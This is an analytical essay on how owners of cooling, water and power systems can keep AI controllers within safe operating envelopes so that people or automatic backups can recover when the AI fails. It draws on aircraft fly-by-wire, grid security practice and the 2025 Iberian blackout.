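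Every five minutes, the AI received a snapshot from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the AI discarded any action in which it had low confidence. It chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfied a list of safety constraints written by the operators. The AI ran in the cloud, and a local control system at the data centre checked each instruction against a separate set of constraints before carrying it out. The second check matters because it does not depend on the AI or the connection to it.

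Operators could switch off AI control at any time. The cooling then returned to the site's ordinary rules, so people did not have to run it by hand. If the AI violated a constraint, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Google also designed the transfer to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

Gamble and Gao report that energy savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. These are the company's own figures, for energy used per unit of cooling compared with the period before AI control. Gamble and Gao say the company deliberately limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings. Within that range, the AI still found methods that surprised the operators, such as using winter weather to make colder water than normal. This probably did no harm to the fallback, since colder water should leave more time before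 the servers overheat.

The example shows that a company can limit an AI, check each of its actions and still save a good deal of energy. It is weaker evidence about recovery, because Gamble and Gao do not say how long the servers would have stayed cool enough if nothing had taken over, or how often operators switched off the AI. They also wrote that Google would widen the AI's range as the technology matured, which would bring larger savings and, presumably, a smaller safety margin.

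By 2025, AI had closed-loop control in the Swiss balancing market and at the Fadhili gas plant. The gas plant's existing safety functions are similar to Google's local check, but they do not guarantee that staff have time to act. In the same year, Stewart and colleagues recommended that utilities keep AI within safe operating parameters. They suggest a simple rule-based checker that could catch errors before anyone acts on them, such as a proposed power flow that breaks a constraint. They say utilities can relax such checks as trust grows, though they think it is good to keep them as a safety net. A utility that relaxes the check because the AI has behaved well loses a protection that did not depend on the AI's behaviour.

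Researchers are also trying to make the checks less restrictive. In Simplex, the main controller may enter only those states from which engineers have proved the backup can recover, so it is kept out of any recoverable states the proof doesn't cover. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, address this for mobile robots by calculating the safe region during operation, for the robot's current situation, and by switching between several backup controllers. They report that the robot stayed safe when they introduced faults, and that the method shielded a controller that had learned by imitation. A network operator might benefit in the same way from recalculating the envelope when another engineer comes on duty, although running a network is very different from guiding a robot along a path.

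### If the model is wrong

The 23% floor gives staff 90 minutes only if the assumed outflow and the sensor reading are correct. If a main bursts and the outflow rises to 900 cubic metres an hour, the 540 cubic metres above the minimum will last 36 minutes. If a faulty sensor reads 300 cubic metres too high, a tank that appears to be at the floor will last only 40 minutes at the normal worst-case outflow. The checker would not detect either problem if it used the same sensor as the AI. ERCOT's long-undetected input errors suggest that this is a real possibility.

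Bayen and colleagues' first model overstated the set of recoverable states because it let the angle of the wing to the oncoming air change instantly. When they added a realistic limit on how fast the angle could change, some aircraft that had counted as safe no longer did. They state that their proofs of safety are valid only within the limits of the model.

Human response is harder still to model. Matni and Oishi call it "extremely difficult" to model a user's control actions explicitly, and often impossible to generalise the result. They deal with this by calculating several sets under different assumptions about what the person will do. A water company could do the same for the time its staff need and for the outflow:

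| Assumption | Floor | Cost per cycle, compared with running down to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 360 cubic metres an hour, 90 minutes | 23% | €18 |
| 500 cubic metres an hour, 90 minutes | 30% | €26 |
| 360 cubic metres an hour, 150 minutes (one person on duty at night) | 35% | €32 |
| 900 cubic metres an hour (burst main), 90 minutes | 50% | €50 |
| 900 cubic metres an hour, 150 minutes | 80% | €86 |

The usual reply to doubts about the model is that engineers who are unsure of a number should choose a pessimistic one. For the tank, moderate caution restricts the AI only a little, but protecting against a burst main on a night with one person on duty leaves it only the top fifth of the tank to work with. The company has to decide which combinations of bad luck it will plan for, and the envelope gives no protection against the rest.

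The company can reduce the uncertainty by running unannounced drills, including some at night, to measure how long staff really take to respond. It could also have the checker compare the tank's actual behaviour with the model, and hand over to staff as soon as the level falls faster than the model's worst case. With a second sensor, this comparison would catch some of the leaks that an AI might otherwise mask.

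A quick response can still be the wrong one. Matni and Oishi describe a crew that accidentally switched a passenger aircraft into a semi-automatic mode during a manual landing. When the pilots tried to abort by raising the nose, the aircraft climbed too quickly and stalled. An envelope that assumes operators will follow the usual procedure is therefore too wide if the AI has left the plant in a configuration where that procedure is harmful.

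### Large networks and bad combinations

An envelope is also hard to calculate for anything much larger than a tank. According to Bayen and colleagues, computers in the late 1990s could handle the backward calculation for two variables, and by 2007 the limit was four or five. A national grid has thousands of voltages and flows. The calculation becomes difficult because it has to cover every combination of values. With 100 points for each variable, four variables need 100 million points and five need 10 billion.

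A grid also has no obvious worst case. In the tank, a higher outflow is always worse, so engineers need to check only the highest. In a grid, extra demand in one city may overload one line and relieve another, so engineers have to search for the combination of demands that does the most harm.

However, operators can use any smaller region that lies wholly inside the envelope instead of finding the exact envelope, though this forbids some safe states. The tutorial's method of simulating one proposed action at a time avoids mapping the region at all. Grid operators could add the loss of the AI to the failures they already simulate for the N-1 criterion, though ERCOT's staff already have to limit those studies.

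Another way to reduce the problem is to restrict the AI to an approved list of configurations. Engineers might select twenty arrangements of a water network, study how each would drift if the AI stopped, write a procedure for each and have the staff practise them. Grid operators' reference configurations are already a modest version of such a list. Unlike limits on levels and flows, a list would also address staff's unfamiliarity with the system's state, and RAND's simulations give some reason to think this would help.

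Restricting the AI to a list of approved arrangements could be expensive. Ten valves that can each be open or closed have 1,024 possible arrangements, so a list of twenty excludes 98% of them, perhaps including the cheapest. An approved arrangement can still be overloaded, so each one needs its own limits. Engineers also have to check the changes between arrangements. Bayen and colleagues allowed ten seconds for an aircraft's flaps to move and treated that time as a separate phase with its own limits, because the aircraft could be safe before and after the change but not during it.

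Simple limits can also miss dangerous combinations of variables that are each within range. Bayen and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is just above its stalling speed and already descending steeply. Neither value breaks a limit, but the aircraft may be bound to stall or descend too fast, whatever the pilot does.

The same thing can happen at the top of the tank. Suppose it overflows at 3,000 cubic metres and nothing stops the pumps automatically. At full speed, the pumps raise the level by 400 cubic metres an hour, or 600 over 90 minutes. A tank at 85% is then outside the envelope, although both the level and the pump speed are ordinary. The same tank is within the envelope if the pumps raise the level by only 200 cubic metres an hour.

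Engineers can respond by making one limit depend on another, here by allowing 80% at full speed and 90% at the lower speed. They can also apply 80% at all times, which is simpler to check but leaves some of the tank unused. Either solution is easy with two variables, but with hundreds, someone first has to find the dangerous combinations. The published account of Google's controller does not explain how the operators chose their constraints or whether these covered combinations.

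### When no state is recoverable

In some processes the envelope is empty. If the town could draw more than 1,900 cubic metres an hour, even a full tank would not last the 90 minutes that the staff need, so no minimum tank level would be enough. Matni and Oishi found that the strictest version of their calculation, in which the automation has to cope with anything the person might do, often left no safe states. They relaxed their assumptions about the person, which is reasonable if those assumptions were unrealistic, but it would not be reasonable to understate the staff's response time just to make the envelope non-empty.

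Other processes have states that people can recover from but cannot always stay within them. An aircraft might be unable to land if it were never allowed to become too slow for a go-around. Likewise, a chemical plant may have to pass through states during start-up that operators could not recover from if the automation failed.

An owner can sometimes solve this by changing the plant or the staffing. In the original example, a person at the pumping station might restart the pumps in 10 minutes. The town would draw 60 cubic metres in that time, so the floor would fall to 7%, and even the schedule that ran the tank down to 8% would be acceptable. An hour of that person's time probably costs more than the 18 euros it would save, but having someone on site could make sense during a start-up that happens twice a year.

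Extra staff cannot help with failures that develop within a second or two, for which Bainbridge wanted an automatic response. An owner who calculates, before installing the AI, which states people can recover will at least know that people cannot be the fallback for such failures.

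## The case that the fallback need not be a person

If people would be too slow to deal with a sudden failure, an owner can use an automatic fallback instead. A more radical view extends this to many slower systems, and holds that the test should be whether something dependable will take over, not whether a person can. A simple automatic controller, a second computer or a protective shutdown may well be more dependable than a tired night shift in the control room.

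The definition of the envelope needs little change, except that the fallback controller's response time replaces the operators'. In the first water tank example, the level fell by 400 cubic metres an hour after the crash, so staff who need 90 minutes must start with 600 cubic metres above the minimum. A float switch that gets the second pump up to speed in five minutes needs only about 33 cubic metres. With the switch fitted, the company could run the tank almost down to its minimum every evening, which is cheaper, but if the switch then jammed, the staff would have only five minutes instead of the 90 they need.

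Supporters of automatic fallback can accept this. They would rather buy a second float switch than pay for a larger night shift. Aircraft designers made a similar choice decades ago.

### Aircraft that only computers can keep steady

The X-29 was an American experimental jet with forward-swept wings, sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *X-29* calls it the most aerodynamically unstable aircraft ever built. In a conventional aircraft, the tail pushes down to balance the lift of the wing, which keeps the aircraft stable but adds drag. The X-29 avoided that drag by doing without natural stability, according to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021). Its flight control system sensed the aircraft's attitude and speed and adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second, so a pilot who took half a second to react would have been up to 20 adjustments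 behind.

The designers had given up stability for performance, much as an optimiser gives up margin to save money. Backups made this possible. Each of three identical boxes held a digital flight control computer and a simpler analog one, which used continuous electrical signals instead of a program. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on. If a second failed, the three analog computers took over, and the system would still work if one of those failed.

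Chacon and McBride (1988), in *Operational Viewpoint of the X-29A Digital Flight Control System*, describe how the aircraft's digital computers exchanged their results in every cycle and checked that they matched. Electronic circuits then passed the middle of the three commands to the actuators that moved the control surfaces. If two computers called for 4 degrees of flap and a faulty one called for 30, the flap would move to 4.

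The X-29 had to return safely after any two failures in its control system. Earls and Sitz (1989), in *Initial Flight Qualification and Operational Maintenance of X-29A Flight Software*, add that the analog backup could recover the aircraft from anywhere in its flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and attitudes in which it was allowed to fly. The main computers could therefore use the whole envelope without putting the aircraft in a state the backup could not handle. NASA judged the risk of total failure to be similar to that of a mechanical failure in a conventional system, and the two X-29s flew 422 research missions.

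The X-29 is strong evidence that people need not be able to take over the fastest part of a control task. It is weaker evidence for leaving a whole system to machines, because the pilot still decided where to fly and could respond to surprises. The main computers also ran about 29,000 instructions that engineers had written and could read. A learned controller would not have such readable instructions, although a good enough backup might make up for that, as in Simplex. The harder condition to meet is that the backup must work everywhere. Engineers could define the flight envelope of one aircraft and test the backup across it, but it is difficult to see what simple controller could work in every configuration of a national grid.

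### Reactor shutdown and load shedding

Infrastructure has its own automatic fallbacks. In a common type of nuclear reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If instruments detect a dangerous condition, or the magnets lose power, the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds, whether or not anyone understands what the plant's other software was doing.

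The fuel still gives off heat, initially at about 6% of full power, so it needs continued cooling. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power for cooling, and three of them melted down.

Grids use automatic load shedding. When consumers draw more power than generators supply, the frequency falls, and if it falls too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves. Relays prevent this by cutting off some consumers so that the rest keep their supply. Under the European Union's network code on emergency and restoration (2017), relays on the continental grid, which normally runs at 50 hertz, must disconnect 5% of a country's demand at 49 hertz. By 48 hertz they must have disconnected about 45% in total, in at least six steps. A country using 30,000 megawatts would shed 1,500 at the first step,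 and if that restored the balance, the frequency would stop falling.

The relays measure the frequency themselves, so they need no instructions from a control room or an AI. They also act far sooner than a person could, so human takeover would be a poor substitute for them in a sudden shortage of generation.

### The claim that AI widens margins

Supporters of this position can also question whether AI would bring a grid closer to its limits. Marot, Rozier and colleagues all worked at RTE, which runs the French high-voltage grid. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), they argue that operators already have to run their systems closer to the limits because equipment is ageing, public opposition slows new construction, and renewable generation adds uncertainty. If they are right, the fair comparison for AI operation is with unaided operators on the same stressed grid,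 not with past grids that had wider margins.

Those operators mostly look for solutions by hand, trying one action after another in a simulator. They can switch lines to reroute power, change generation, cut some consumption or use batteries, but they have to find out which of these would work at the time. They also have to act early enough, because starting a power station can take hours, although switching a line is quick. Marot and colleagues want an AI assistant to help operators use at least twice as much of this flexibility.

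Suppose a power line can carry 1,000 megawatts and the operators have it at 980. An AI finds a switching action they would have missed, which cuts the flow to 900 and widens the margin from 20 megawatts to 100. If the AI then crashes, the switches stay where they are, and the operators have a safer line than they would have had without it, at least until demand changes.

Better measurement could have a similar effect. According to *AI for the Grid*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, operators have traditionally given power lines fixed, cautious ratings. AI can estimate from the weather how much a line can carry, so operators can raise the limit on a cool, windy day and lower it on a hot, still one, when the fixed rating would have hidden a danger.

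But CSIS presents the raised limits mainly as a way to get more power through existing lines. If a company raises a line's limit from 1,000 megawatts to 1,200 and then sends 1,150 through it, the margin is only 50 megawatts. If the AI stops and the operators return to the fixed rating, they have to move 150 megawatts elsewhere. As with the boiler at 99 bar, the owner decides whether to keep the extra margin the tool creates or use it up.

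Marot and colleagues propose a design and describe what they hope it will achieve, but they report no measured results and do not claim that AI widens physical margins. One benefit they expect is that grid operating costs would rise by a few per cent instead of doubling, so some of the gain would go to saving money. They also reject a fully autonomous grid, because they think only people can reasonably provide the coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanations that such a system needs today. They want operators to stay in charge and, like Bainbridge, want them to keep in practice by solving problems by hand. Their argument supports giving operators better tools but does not show that operators are unnecessary.

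### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

An AI-run data centre or factory can often stop without endangering anyone, but shutting down a power grid is dangerous because hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks depend on it. A grid's automatic fallbacks therefore have to keep most of it running, and those in Spain and Portugal failed to do so on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, does not list AI among the causes in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), but the event is a rare test of such fallbacks on a real grid.

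The trouble was excessive voltage. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work, but they disconnect to protect themselves when the voltage gets too high. At 12:32:57, a transformer tripped, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. The voltage rose, and another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, followed within a second by 928 more. Each disconnection protected the plant but raised the voltage for the others. By 12:33:21, the remaining alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

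Carbon Brief, a climate news site, reports that the frequency fell to 48 hertz and relays began to shed load by disconnecting consumers. ENTSO-E concludes that this could not stop the blackout because the underlying problem was overvoltage. Shedding load may even have made the overvoltage worse, since lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, likewise found that the defence systems activated as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind.

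The same blackout is also one of the best arguments for more automation. Spain had shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, but people had to connect them manually. Only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. No human takeover could have worked in the 24 seconds after the first large trip, however skilled the operators were. ENTSO-E recommends updating the automatic defences to deal with fast changes in voltage.

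That would help against a repeat, but ENTSO-E calls this the first overvoltage blackout of its kind in Europe, and engineers design automatic responses for the failures they expect. A study of the X-15 rocket plane makes the same point in a passage quoted second-hand on Yarchive, an archive of online discussions. Its example is a nose wheel that came down by accident at more than four times the speed of sound. Few designers would have built in an automatic response to that, but the pilot landed safely.

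People also had to restart the Iberian grid. Some areas waited up to 16 hours for power, which heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* describes as an impressive recovery given the scale of the outage. Operators have hours rather than seconds to restart a grid, and they start from a switched-off state covered by written procedures rather than from a configuration that an AI chose. A shutdown can therefore solve the problem of unfamiliar configurations, but it causes a blackout. Even if the fallback is automatic, the owner still needs skilled staff to restart the system.

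### Backups that fail together

Redundancy works well when the copies fail independently. Suppose each of three controllers fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three will fail on the same day once in a billion days. But if 1% of each controller's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a bad software update, they will fail together about once in 100,000 days. That is 10,000 times as often, and adding a fourth copy of the same controller would barely reduce the rate.

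The X-29's three digital computers all ran the same software. Comparing their outputs could reveal a broken computer, but a mistake in the program would have produced three identical wrong answers. The analog computers gave some protection against this because they worked differently. They also had their own sensors for air pressure and for how fast the aircraft was turning.

Three copies of one AI would have the same weakness. In a storm unlike anything in their training data, they would probably all choose the same bad action, and a vote among them would approve it. Training each one separately might help, though less if they all learned from the same records. An older rule-based controller makes a better backup because it is less likely to make the same mistake as the AI.

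Redundant sensors can also fail together, as when dirt or damage makes several of an aircraft's sensors give the same wrong reading. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, current monitoring relies mainly on checking whether readings agree, which would not detect this. A water company with two level sensors in one blocked pipe has the same problem.

The equipment that manages the backups can cause trouble too. Developers of an experimental version of the F-16 fighter let its three computer channels run out of step because they thought this would protect against lightning and electromagnetic interference. According to *Design for Validation*, many of the faults in test flights came from unexpected interactions between the unsynchronised channels and the system that managed the redundancy.

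A backup also has to take over at the right time. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* warns that software which does the wrong thing is often more dangerous than software which stops. Late in the first X-29's flight programme, engineers found in testing that the aircraft could become unstable if an air sensor was wrong by an amount too small to count as a failure. They had previously tested only normal readings and complete failures. Similarly, an AI that gradually moves a network towards a limit might never do anything odd enough to trigger the backup.

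### What the backup inherits

An automatic fallback can also take over too late, or when the system is in a configuration it cannot handle. Suppose the water company's AI has closed the valve between the second pump and the tank so that the pump's water goes to another district. The controller crashes, and the float switch starts the pump when it should. The water still goes to the other district, and the tank keeps emptying.

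The company can prevent this by forbidding the AI to close the valve, or by having the float switch open it as well. Either solution is cheap, but someone has to realise that the valve matters. The AI therefore still has to stay within limits when the fallback is automatic, though they may be much wider than those needed for a human fallback.

Data centre cooling, where Google already fell back on ordinary automatic rules, fits this position well. A chemical process may fit if it can shut down safely from every state the AI uses and the owner can afford the lost production. A water tank with a float switch and a valve that the AI cannot close may also fit. For a nuclear reactor, the position holds for stopping the chain reaction, but the owner still needs a reliable way to cool the fuel afterwards.

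This argument applies only partly to a national grid. Automatic equipment is the right fallback for changes that happen within seconds, and requiring a human one would make the grid less safe. But no automatic fallback yet covers every way a grid can fail, and people have to restore power if the grid collapses. They also have to take over the slower decisions about generation, lines and maintenance if the AI is unavailable for days, unless another program can make those decisions. When people do take over, the state in which the AI left the grid determines how long they have to act.

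## Whether optimisation uses up the time operators need

The link between margin and time is fairly easy to calculate for an overhead power line. Current heats the conductor, which lengthens and sags towards whatever is below. But a thick metal cable takes several minutes to warm up, so a line can carry too much current for a while before it gets too hot, and operators can use that time to reduce the current.

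### How many minutes a margin is worth

If the current stays constant, the conductor's temperature settles above that of the surrounding air by an amount proportional to the square of the current. After the current changes, the temperature approaches its new value exponentially. The time constant is the time it takes to cover about 63% of the remaining difference.

These figures are illustrative. At its rated current, the line settles at 40 degrees above the air temperature, the most its owner permits. Its thermal time constant is 15 minutes. A fault elsewhere in the grid then diverts current equal to 45% of the rated current onto the line.

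Suppose the line was running at 70% of its rating. Its temperature rise was 0.7² × 40, or 19.6 degrees. The fault takes the current to 115%, at which the rise would eventually settle at 1.15² × 40, or 52.9 degrees. The conductor has 33.3 degrees to go, and it passes the limit of 40 when 12.9 of them remain:

t = 15 × ln(33.3 / 12.9) ≈ 14 minutes

From 95%, the line starts at 36.1 degrees above the air and heads for 78.4:

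t = 15 × ln(42.3 / 38.4) ≈ 1.5 minutes

The heavily loaded line starts closer to its limit and also heats up faster.

| Loading before the fault | Rise before (degrees) | Rise it would settle at afterwards (degrees) | Time until the limit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 12.1 | 40.0 | Never exceeds it |
| 60% | 14.4 | 44.1 | 29.7 |
| 70% | 19.6 | 52.9 | 14.2 |
| 80% | 25.6 | 62.5 | 7.4 |
| 90% | 32.4 | 72.9 | 3.1 |
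| 95% | 36.1 | 78.4 | 1.5 |

Above 60%, each extra ten percentage points cuts the time roughly in half. Suppose the operators need ten minutes to see the alarm, choose a power station to turn down and wait for its output to fall. Going from 60% to 70% takes away more than 15 minutes but still leaves them enough time, whereas losing less than seven more minutes by going to 80% makes them too late. An owner who raises the loading gradually could therefore use up most of the time without noticing, because normal operation doesn't show how long the staff would have. The real decline may be steeper, since a fault usually diverts more current when the whole grid is heavily loaded.

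### Preventive and corrective security

At 55% loading, the fault takes the line exactly to its rated current, so the line does not overheat and nobody has to act. Engineers call this preventive security, because they choose the loading in advance so that the grid meets the N-1 criterion without further action. Under corrective security, they let a fault push a line over its long-term limit and rely on a person or an automatic system to reduce the flow before the line overheats. Grid operators may give a line a second, higher rating for this purpose, valid for a set number of minutes.

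If the line is rated at 1,000 megawatts, preventive security allows it to carry 550. It can carry about 750 if operators reliably act within ten minutes, and 950 if an automatic scheme turns down a power station within a minute. Such automatic schemes are common, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from an American electricity research institute.

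The extra 200 or 400 megawatts are safe only if the action follows. Whoever has to take it, whether a person with a telephone or an AI, becomes part of the safety case, which is the argument an owner makes to show that the grid is safe.

If an AI has this job and crashes while the line is carrying 950 megawatts, the grid is no longer secure, even though the line does not overheat and there may be no alarm. The next fault would leave people a minute and a half to do a job that takes ten minutes, so they have to bring the flow down to 750 megawatts before it happens. They may have weeks to do this on a calm day but only minutes in a thunderstorm, and the storm may also be what stopped the AI.

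How much the owner gains from the AI therefore depends on which failures the owner plans for. If the owner assumes that the AI and another line will never fail within the same few minutes, it can run the line at 950 and rely on staff to reduce the flow after the AI crashes. If it wants to survive both failures together with only staff as a backup, it has to stay at 750, and the AI adds nothing to the line's capacity. A second automatic scheme, independent of the AI, would let the owner run the line at 950 and still survive both failures.

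### Theories that efficiency breeds fragility

The law of stretched systems predicts that owners will use the extra capacity. Two mathematical theories reach similar conclusions by different routes.

*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) studies systems designed to perform well despite a known pattern of disturbances. In one of its models, a designer places firebreaks in a forest, knowing that sparks fall more often in some places than in others. The best layout has many firebreaks where sparks are common and large unbroken stands of trees where sparks are rare.

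A simple version, with invented numbers, is a row of 100 trees in which lightning hits the western half 99 times out of 100. Ten evenly spaced firebreaks would divide the row into stands of about nine trees, and each fire would burn one stand. A better layout uses the same ten firebreaks to divide the western half into stands of five and leaves the eastern half as a single stand of 50. The average fire then burns about 5.5 trees. But if the weather changes and lightning hits both halves equally often, the average rises to 27.5 trees, compared with about nine for the evenly spaced layout.

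Carlson and Doyle conclude that highly optimised systems are robust against the disturbances their designers planned for, but extremely sensitive to unexpected ones and to design flaws. Their theory assumes a designer who knows how likely each disturbance is and optimises the whole system at once. That assumption fits a national grid poorly, because many companies have built it over decades, but it is a better fit for an AI that has learned from past data to minimise cost.

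Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, model a power grid without assuming that a designer optimises it. Demand grows slowly, which pushes the lines closer to their limits. When overloads cause a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines involved, and demand starts to use up the new capacity. Together, the growth in demand and the upgrades bring the grid to a critical loading. Failures mostly stay small below this level, but the risk of a very large cascade rises sharply above it. They also find that some ways of preventing small blackouts could eventually make large ones more likely.

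Both theories predict a power law, in which large blackouts are rarer than small ones but far more common than under a bell curve. For example, if blackouts ten times as large happen a tenth as often, the large ones do as much damage in total as the small ones. Dobson and colleagues report that blackout records from several countries roughly follow this pattern. The records are therefore consistent with a grid that drifts towards its limits, but they aren't enough to determine which theory is right, because both fit and other processes can also produce power laws. The test also depends most on the largest blackouts, which have the fewest examples.

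Dobson and colleagues model cascades of overloaded lines but not voltage or the movements of generators, and neither theory gives the number of minutes operators have to respond. The theories do make it more plausible that owners will use whatever margin a better controller frees, and the line calculation shows how that would affect the time available.

### An AI that relieves overloaded lines

An AI tested on a simulated grid illustrates both the benefit and the fragility of optimised operation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that building enough lines for static operation would cost too much, so operators "will have to push the grid closer to its limit". Every five minutes, the AI can switch connections or change the output of power stations on a grid with 186 lines.

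In earlier tests, the combination had a survival rate of 82%, compared with 75% for software that could only change the output of power stations, and it cut the cost of those changes by 60%. So in simulation, at least, a grid can become both cheaper to run and less likely to collapse.

Fuxjäger and colleagues then tested how a day's switching plan would perform if its forecasts were wrong. They raised or lowered all wind generation by 10%, or raised it by a quarter in one half of the grid and lowered it by a quarter in the other. More than 75% of the planned actions still reduced congestion. A small share did much worse than taking no action, with overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. Carlson and Doyle would expect roughly this result, although a few actions also turned out badly when the forecasts were right.

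How they trained the software matters more for the question of time. Its reward depends on how far lines exceed their limits, and it does not search for improvements while no line is overloaded. It is therefore not trained to keep a line at 70% rather than 95%, although the difference in time is almost 13 minutes in the illustrative calculation. At 95%, a five-minute cycle could be too slow even for the AI. Machine learning does not require this design, and engineers could also reward spare capacity. They would probably have to if people were going to be the backup.

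### Spain's thirty minutes

No AI has yet controlled a national grid through a large blackout, so the best available test is the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when people handled most of the grid's operation. The final cascade took seconds, but the half hour before it shows how a grid can lose its margin while operators are working to protect it.

*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes two oscillations, in which groups of generators swing against each other and power surges back and forth. The controls of a single wind or solar plant caused the first. In the second, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe, a pattern engineers knew well. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) traces what happened next, based on the European expert panel's final report.

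| Time | Event | Time left before the first large trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | Voltage in Spain begins to vary significantly | About two hours |
| 12:03 | First oscillation, lasting about five minutes | 30 minutes |
| 12:19 | Second oscillation, lasting about three minutes | 14 minutes |
| 12:32:00 | Output of large renewable plants starts to fall, by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds | 57 seconds |
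| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | None |

Operators at Red Eléctrica damped the oscillations by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France, disconnecting some shunt reactors and changing how the direct-current link to France worked. All but the last raised the voltage. Power lines produce reactive power, which raises voltage, and also consume it, but they consume less when they carry less current. Spreading the flow over more lines and cutting exports reduced the load on each line, which left the conductors further from overheating but the grid closer to an overvoltage.

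This complicates the idea of running "closer to the limits", because the operators gained one kind of margin while losing another. What they did would therefore have complied with a rule that only capped line loading.

Most of these controls were manual. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's first report, lists connecting lines, switching reactors and changing transformer settings as manual actions. Generators, some large consumers and electronic devices such as converter stations can adjust their reactive power automatically. In Spain, however, wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage.

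EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and found that operators had switched one reactor six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two voltage settings on the direct-current links, an average of one action every 25 seconds. The programs that check whether a grid could survive its next fault typically run every five, ten or fifteen minutes, so when operators work this fast, the grid may no longer be in the state that was last checked. There is no public information on which programs the Spanish control room had.

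Two large Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's work. Both own power stations, and one dispute is whether power stations did enough to control the voltage, so EPRI's criticism of the control room calls for some caution. The pace of switching is less open to interpretation, because EPRI drew its list from the panel's report.

#### The last minute

At 12:32 the voltage began rising too fast for operators to control manually. When the renewable plants reduced their output by 500 megawatts, they also absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power, because the two were in a fixed ratio. The Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 megavars until it tripped, and each loss of absorption raised the voltage further.

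The transformer at Granada tripped when the voltage on its high-voltage side was 417.9 kilovolts. Spain's upper limit was 435, so the control room still saw a margin of about 17 kilovolts. But Albustami and Taha point out that protection relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on the other side of a transformer, where it can be higher. At Granada, there was no margin left at the point where the relay measured the voltage. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* notes that the panel could not explain two of the later trips in its first report.

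Power Magazine reports that operators disconnected some of the reactors still connected when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. Minutes later they were reconnecting reactors, which ENTSO-E says helped to stabilise the voltage until 12:32. The panel judged that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, and that only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage rise.

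#### What the panel blamed

ENTSO-E says there was no single cause. Its panel faults the renewable plants' fixed ratio, conventional power stations that gave too little support, reactors that needed manual switching, and protection settings that did not match the requirements or the grid's needs. It also blames the narrow gap between the highest voltage Spain allowed and the voltage at which plants disconnect. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kilovolts.

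Of the companies involved, Red Eléctrica maintains that its reactors worked properly but, as static equipment, cannot replace the dynamic control that certain power stations have to provide. EPRI emphasises how few of those stations were running. Fifteen gas-fired units had disconnected between eight and ten that morning because of the market's schedule, and the number of scheduled units that could control voltage was the lowest of the year.

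That schedule is the closest thing in this case to optimisation. An electricity market chooses the cheapest generators that satisfy its rules, and the operator can add others when it needs them for security. One unit in Andalusia was unavailable that day, and Gouverneur reports that Red Eléctrica concluded that morning that it did not need a replacement. In recorded calls that Endesa gave to EPRI, operators said the south was short of plants that could control voltage, and that the market's order of merit was an obstacle to getting more. Bialek reports that the operator did tell another plant to connect, but the blackout happened before it did.

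Cost minimisation seems to have contributed to the thin margin, though nobody has shown that a schedule with more margin would have prevented the blackout. Operators had half an hour after the first oscillation, but less than a minute once the danger was obvious. The half hour was enough to take dozens of actions but not to start a gas-fired plant, and EPRI asks why they did not use fast-starting hydroelectric plants.

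Automation might have given the operators more time. France switches about half of its comparable equipment automatically, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, an automatic scheme switched 35 devices in quick succession during a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. An AI could presumably do the same. But if a company then relied on fast switching to schedule even fewer voltage-controlling plants, it would be using corrective security again, and its safety case would depend on the AI.

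### Dynamic line ratings

Dynamic line ratings, which follow the weather instead of staying at one cautious value, can reveal extra time for operators as well as extra capacity.

Suppose the illustrative conductor can safely reach 75°C and its fixed rating assumes an air temperature of 35°C, which gives the permitted rise of 40 degrees. When the air is at 15°C, the conductor can safely rise by 60 degrees. A line at 95% of its fixed rating would then take 12.5 minutes to overheat after the fault, instead of 1.5. The operators have the extra 11 minutes even without the dynamic rating, but they would not know about them.

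The cooler air raises the line's dynamic rating by about 22%, and the owner may prefer to sell that extra capacity. If the owner then loads the line to 95% of the new rating, the same fault leaves operators just under two minutes to act, and almost all the extra time the cooler air could have given them is lost.

With the air at 45°C, a line at 95% of its fixed rating would settle at 81°C, six degrees over its limit, even without a fault. In that case, a dynamic rating would make the optimiser reduce the flow, which would give operators more time. Wind often matters more than air temperature and can drop quickly, so an owner who relies on a windy day's rating also needs to know how fast the line would heat up if the wind dropped.

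### Giving the optimiser a time limit

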